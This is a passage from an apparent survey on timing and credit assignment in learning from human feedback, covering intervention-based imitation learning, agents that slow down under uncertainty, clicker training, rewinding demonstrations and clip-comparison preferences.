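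The learner fits these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula that *Pref-GUIDE* applies to ratings, but it scores each segment by its total cost, the sum of c(s, a) over its steps. As in TAMER's combined prediction, the learner fits only a total, so it can assign no cost to most steps in a segment. If braking before a bend also appears in many quiet segments but speeding up doesn't, the learner fits the comparisons better by assigning a higher cost to speeding up. If the two always occur together, the comparisons don't determine which should have the higher cost.

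The comparisons also leave the overall level of cost undetermined, because adding the same amount to every step changes both totals equally. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a *noisy-expert loss*. They take an action a* by the supervisor, add random noise ε, and train the cost function to predict the size of the noise:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

If the human steered at 0.1 and the added noise is 0.3, the cost of steering at 0.4 in that state should be 0.3. This keeps the costs realistic, but it treats errors of the same size as equally bad, whether they turn the car toward an obstacle or away from it.

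Finally, the learner trains the policy π to reduce

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²,

plus a penalty on large network weights. The second term copies the supervisor and applies only where she was in control. The first applies everywhere, so the agent can learn to avoid a drift that she never showed it how to prevent.

### Asking the supervisor how late she was

LfDI needs to know α for each takeover. People are poor at giving exact numbers, so Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to choose one of four levels:

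1. The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It has made a significant mistake, such as one that will cause a crash within 10 steps, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. It is in a critical state and will fail unless she acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or she has taken over too late to save it.

These levels describe how bad the situation had become rather than how much time had passed, which makes them easier to judge. They can reflect a slow reaction as well as deliberate patience. But a supervisor who was looking away may not know when the trouble began, and she reports a level only after a takeover. For a segment without a takeover, the learner's update has to rely on an assumption about how much error she would have tolerated, even if she wasn't watching.

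Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors on three simulated driving tasks. A run ended if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Distances in the table are in the simulator's units.

| Task and measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, termination rate | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Highway, distance traveled | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Roundabout, termination rate | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
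| Roundabout, task completion | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Intersection, termination rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Intersection, task completion | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The large advantage on Highway came with driving only slightly slower than HG-DAgger's. EIL drove fastest and failed every time, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to it counting steps as approved when a late supervisor had not yet intervened. At the roundabout, however, EIL terminated less often than HG-DAgger. At the intersection, all the methods completed the task about equally often, possibly because other simulated vehicles crashed and blocked the road.

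Highway also had the most data, with more than 2,200 takeovers, but the policy still failed in a third of its runs.

Much of LfDI's gain over HG-DAgger on Highway depended on the supervisors' reports. Before each run, the researchers gave the supervisor a target threshold, which they raised as the policy improved to imitate her growing trust in it. When they used these targets as labels instead of her own reports, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. LfDI kept about half its advantage, but the targets had guided the supervisor, so they still contained some information about how late she was. With the comparisons alone, without the noisy-expert loss, the rate was 0.99, even with five cost functions instead of one.

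### What lateness costs when the corrections are equally good

People can't control a simulated humanoid well enough to rescue it, so Zhu and colleagues used a trained policy as the supervisor in their Humanoid experiment. This let them set the takeover threshold exactly and train HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different average delays. The agent earned an average reward of 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay, a fall of about 20% from low to high.

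The same expert supplied the corrections each time, so her skill can't explain the difference. Skill is a separate factor. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that on simulated robot tasks, HG-DAgger is competitive when the expert always succeeds but falls behind as the corrections get worse.

Taking over too soon can also hurt learning. When Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated supervisor took over, EIL learned best at an intermediate setting. The agent learned very little if the supervisor hardly ever stepped in, but a supervisor who stepped in too readily kept it from making mistakes it could learn from. Zhu and colleagues' low-delay supervisor may not have been strict enough to prevent such mistakes.

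With the high-delay data, LfDI scored 3863, recovering roughly 60% of what HG-DAgger had lost to the delay, although results varied by about 300 points in either direction. The test also suits LfDI unusually well, because the simulated supervisor measures error by how far the agent's action is from the supervisor's own, which is close to what the noisy-expert loss teaches the cost function to predict. A real person may ignore a large harmless deviation and object to a small dangerous one.

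## Can the interaction be changed to make the target clearer?

In Zhu and colleagues' work, supervisors reported how bad things had become before they took over, which gave the learner information that the timing didn't provide. A designer can also change the training session so that fewer actions could have prompted each signal.

### Slowing the agent down

The simplest change is to give the trainer more time. As Knox and Stone concluded, several steps per second are too many for her to label individually. The gamma distribution from *Design Principles* gives a rough idea of how long a step needs to be. If the distribution starts at 0.3 seconds and the trainer responds to the start of each action, these shares of her signals arrive before the next action begins:

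| Length of a time step | Signals that arrive during the target action |
|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 16% |
| 1 s | 71% |
| 2 s | 98% |

With two-second steps, naive timestamp matching would nearly always be right about an action that the trainer judged on sight.

A simulator, unlike a real helicopter, can reach that speed by running in slow motion, which leaves the task unchanged but makes the session longer. A simulated TurtleBot slowed from 33 milliseconds to two seconds per step would take about two hours to do what the real one did in two minutes. If the agent instead holds each action for longer, the session stays short but the task changes, because a car that must push the same way for two seconds may be unable to reverse direction when it needs to.

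Slow motion also reduces the number of actions that pass while the trainer reacts, but not the number that pass while she waits for an outcome. If she waits to see whether the car in Mountain Car reaches the top, the car takes the same number of actions to get there at any playback speed.

### An agent that slows down when it is uncertain

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, slowed the agent only where feedback would be most useful. Their participants used reward and punishment to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The program kept a probability for each task that the trainer might have in mind. From these it calculated Pr(a), the probability that action a was the best one in the current state, and then the *entropy* of those probabilities,

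H = −Σₐ Pr(a) · ln Pr(a).

Entropy is zero when one action is certainly best and highest when all actions are equally likely to be. The time until the next action, in seconds, was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))).

A dog that was certain of its next move took a step about every 0.51 seconds. The interval rose to 0.72 seconds when one action had a 90% chance of being best and another had 10%, and to 1.81 seconds when two actions were equally likely to be best. The dog could still move quickly down a long hallway without knowing which room the trainer wanted, because every possible task required the same next step.

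Peng and colleagues based the range of speeds on Hockley's experiments, in which average response times ran from about 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. They considered half a second generally long enough for a trainer to respond, but even the shortest of those averages is longer. At top speed, a typical signal would therefore arrive during the next action. This matters less than it would if the dog always moved fast, because the program used top speed only when its uncertainty about what to do was low.

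In the main experiment, 60 people recruited online each trained two dogs in three simulated homes. The table compares dogs that moved at a constant speed with the adaptive dog when participants had no explanation of its changing speed.

| Measure | Adaptive against 0.5 s per step | Adaptive against 2 s per step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks trained successfully | No significant difference | No significant difference |
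| Time to learn the task | No significant difference | Less |
| Actions to learn the task | Fewer | No significant difference |

The adaptive agent took about as little time as the fast agent and about as few actions as the slow one, so Peng and colleagues' claim that it "dominates" the others is too strong. The combination is still useful, particularly for a robot that wears out or can do damage with each wrong action.

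Participants gave the adaptive dog feedback more often when it was moving slowly. One of them said that the slower pace was less stressful and left time to decide. But the dog slowed down where it was uncertain, so it may also have done more things there that needed feedback. In a preliminary test with constant speeds, slower dogs also received more feedback, which supports the researchers' explanation. Given what is known about reaction times, it is reasonable to expect that a slower pace also helps match feedback to the right action. But Peng and colleagues measured only how much feedback people gave and how well the dogs learned, not whether each signal was credited to the action the trainer meant.

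However, of the 87% of participants who expressed a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed to a changing one because they found the dog easier to predict or control. Telling people in advance that speed reflected confidence led them to give more feedback, but made little difference to accuracy, time or the number of actions.

### Marking the moment with a click

Animal trainers also face delays between an action and its reward. If a dog sits at the far end of a field, the trainer can't give it a treat until she gets there, and by then it may be standing again. In clicker training, at the moment the dog sits, she presses a small device that makes a sharp sound, then brings the food. The dog has already learned that food follows the click because she has paired them many times.

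Laboratory experiments show why an immediate signal might help. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes a 1948 experiment in which G. Robert Grice taught rats to choose between black and white. Rats that received food immediately needed a median of 20 trials. With a five-second delay, the median rose to 580. A third group also waited five seconds but got an immediate signal that food was coming. Its median was 155, so the signal eliminated about three quarters of the trials the delay had added.

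The three main explanations of how the click works make different predictions. If the click has become a small reward in itself, it should be able to teach a new behavior without food, at least for a while. If it works by making a moment stand out, it should help even an animal that has never heard it paired with food. If it bridges the gap before the reward, a sound that fills most of the delay should work better than a short one.

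The strongest evidence is for the click as a reward. B. F. Skinner paired a sound with food 60 times for four rats, then gave them a lever that produced only the sound. They pressed it often at first, but almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. Feng and colleagues conclude that clicks probably act as learned rewards and may also mark and bridge.

A well-timed signal may not be enough to train an animal if the signal doesn't also predict food. *Function matters*, a review of clicker terminology, describes an experiment in which pigeons got food one minute after pecking the correct key. One color of light appeared right after a correct peck and another just before the food. After a wrong peck, the colors appeared in the opposite order and no food came. In experiments that separate marking the correct action from preceding food, closeness to the food seems to influence behavior most, according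 to the review.

Outside the laboratory, the benefit is hard to detect. Feng and colleagues found five studies comparing a clicker-type signal plus food with food alone in companion animals, and only one, with dwarf goats, found faster learning. Smith and Davis (2008) found that the clicker did not shorten dogs' training, although the dogs kept up the behavior longer once the rewards stopped. In Chiandetti (2016), dogs learned equally well with a clicker, another sound or food alone. Miniature pigs learned complex behaviors faster with a clicker in *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (2020), but the comparison was with a human voice, which may already have had other meanings for them.

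These results needn't contradict Grice's. In ordinary clicker training, the food usually follows soon after the behavior, so the click has little delay to make up for. Feng and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that some of the companion animals had heard the click paired with food only 20 times, whereas Skinner used 50 to 200 pairings.

For a learning agent, the trainer's key press already serves the same purpose as the click in clicker training, because the program needs no food and the designer decides in advance what the signal means. Clicker training shortens the wait between the signal and the reward, but it doesn't remove the trainer's reaction time, because she still has to see the behavior and move her thumb.

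Separating the signal that marks an action from the reward that judges it could still be useful when the judgment is slow. A trainer could press one key as soon as something caught her attention, then decide whether it was good or bad and press another. If the first press came 0.4 seconds after the action and the second came after 1.5, the learner could use the earlier press to find the target action. This would help only if noticing an action is quicker and more consistent in timing than judging it. It would also double the number of key presses.

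### Teaching a robot dog

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues adapted clicker training to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, in 2002. In their patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, the word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaces food. The trainer can choose a marker other than "good", but it should be quick to give and easy for the robot to detect.

AIBO has many built-in behaviors, and a graph specifies which ones can follow which. When the robot hears "good", it tries behaviors close to the one it just performed. To teach it to dig, for example, the trainer says "good" when it sits. The robot then pushes with both front legs, and she says nothing. It lifts its left front paw as if to wave, which is closer to digging, so she says "good" again. When it finally digs, she says "Bravo" and gives the command she wants to use in future.

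The marker guides the robot to a behavior that it would rarely perform by chance. In an earlier prototype without the marker, the trainer waited for the right behavior and named it, which took too long when there were many behaviors to name.

A new ambiguity appears at the end, because the command could mean digging alone or the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. To find out which, the robot performs all three behaviors when it next hears the command. It keeps the sequence if the trainer rewards it, and otherwise tries shorter versions until she does. In Real-time COACH, the trainer made a similar choice by using a different button to reward a long history. AIBO needs no extra button, but the trainer has to watch several wrong performances.

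In *Human-Robot Interaction*, a summary of his research, Oudeyer calls the technique promising for teaching unusual behaviors and sequences. Knox and Stone point out that the robot's training was not evaluated with an explicit measure of performance. Timing is also easy in this example because sitting and waving are separate, recognizable behaviors. A trainer who said "good" to a robot that adjusted its steering 30 times a second would have no such distinct behavior to refer to.

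### Going back to the moment

Recording the agent's behavior lets a trainer find the target action after she has reacted. She can pause, step backward and mark the frame where the mistake began, so her feedback is linked to the time of the action instead of the time of her response. The screen can also show the action logged at each frame. That would have prevented the confusion with Nexi, whose log recorded a new action while the trainer was still watching the old one.

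Rating a recording while it plays doesn't remove reaction time. Mariooryad and Busso's annotators watched recorded conversations, and their ratings still lagged by about three seconds. A recording helps because the trainer can pause and go back, but this takes time. Ten minutes of TurtleBot driving contains about 18,000 steps, too many to inspect one by one. A trainer would have to mark the start and end of longer segments, and for a gradual drift she might be unsure where to put the start even with the video paused.

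In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) let people rewind an agent while it was still learning. The agent played Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The teacher could stop training and step back through up to 50 earlier states, or up to 50 states before the frog's death if it had recently died. Once she chose a state, the program restored both the game and the learner's weights to that point, and she took control.

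Rewinding avoids the main problem with late takeovers because the teacher can begin her demonstration before the mistake instead of showing only how to recover from it. The program also discards whatever the agent learned during the rewound part, so the agent doesn't keep wrong lessons when she responds late.

Burn and colleagues tested the system with 49 college students, who each had up to ten minutes to teach an agent. These agents learned a better policy in less time than agents without a teacher, and did about as well as agents taught by trained programs. No group of human teachers could take over but not rewind, so the comparison doesn't show how much rewinding contributed. The study also tested teaching by demonstration, and a trainer who gives only good or bad signals might use the controls differently.

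Reaction time became a problem again once the teacher took over, because the game ran faster than she could respond. Whenever she pressed nothing, the program recorded a decision to stand still, and the agent learned from it even if she was only thinking. A simulator can put a frog back on the pavement, but nobody can return a real car to the moment before a crash. With a physical robot, the trainer can rewind the recording but can't try again from the same state.

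Letting people see clearly what they are labeling can improve teaching in other ways. Oudeyer describes a study in which more than 100 museum visitors each used one of several interfaces to teach a robot the names of objects. Visitors gave better training examples when they used a phone that showed them what the robot could see. They were pointing out objects rather than moments, but a trainer who marks a recording has a similar advantage over one who presses a key and relies on the learner to pick the right action.

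### Comparing recorded clips

A trainer can avoid choosing a moment by watching two short clips and saying which shows better behavior. Her answer applies to each clip as a whole, so it doesn't matter whether she takes one second or ten. *Pref-GUIDE* also learns from comparisons, but it derives them from live ratings, which still lag behind the behavior they rate.

A common way to learn from such answers is to estimate a reward r for each state-action pair and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the total for each clip, as LfDI does with costs. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

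The uncertainty about timing is gone, but the learner still doesn't know which action in the clip mattered. If the trainer prefers clip A to clip B, and P is the probability that the formula gave to that choice, the slope of ln P with respect to r is 1 − P for every step in A and −(1 − P) for every step in B. When each pair has its own estimate, one answer therefore raises the estimates for all the steps in the preferred clip equally. A two-second clip from the TurtleBot would contain about 60 steps, so a single good turn would get no more credit than any other step in the clip. The learner can separate the turn from the other steps only through comparisons in which it appears with different steps around it.

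Shorter clips contain fewer candidates, but they also show the trainer less. She may not can tell from a quarter of a second whether a car is drifting or holding its lane. Clips can also mislead her about a recovery. If one clip shows a car steering back from the edge of the road and the other shows a car driving down the middle, she may prefer the second because it looks safer. The learner then lowers its estimate for steering back, even though that was the right action from that position.

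In a simulator, a designer can reduce both problems by starting the two clips from the same state and letting the agent act differently in each. Steps the clips share add the same amount to both totals and cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the steps that differ. The trainer is also comparing two responses to the same situation, so a car that starts near the edge no longer looks worse just for starting there.

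Comparing clips yields information more slowly than rating behavior as it happens. If watching two clips and answering takes six seconds, a person can make 100 comparisons in ten minutes, each recording only which clip was better. GUIDE's participants supplied about 1,200 ratings in the same time, though many repeated the previous rating. Comparing clips also rules out immediate correction. A trainer can press a key to object while a robot is drifting and watch it change course, but by the time someone compares recordings of the drift, the robot may have repeated it many times or already be following a different policy.
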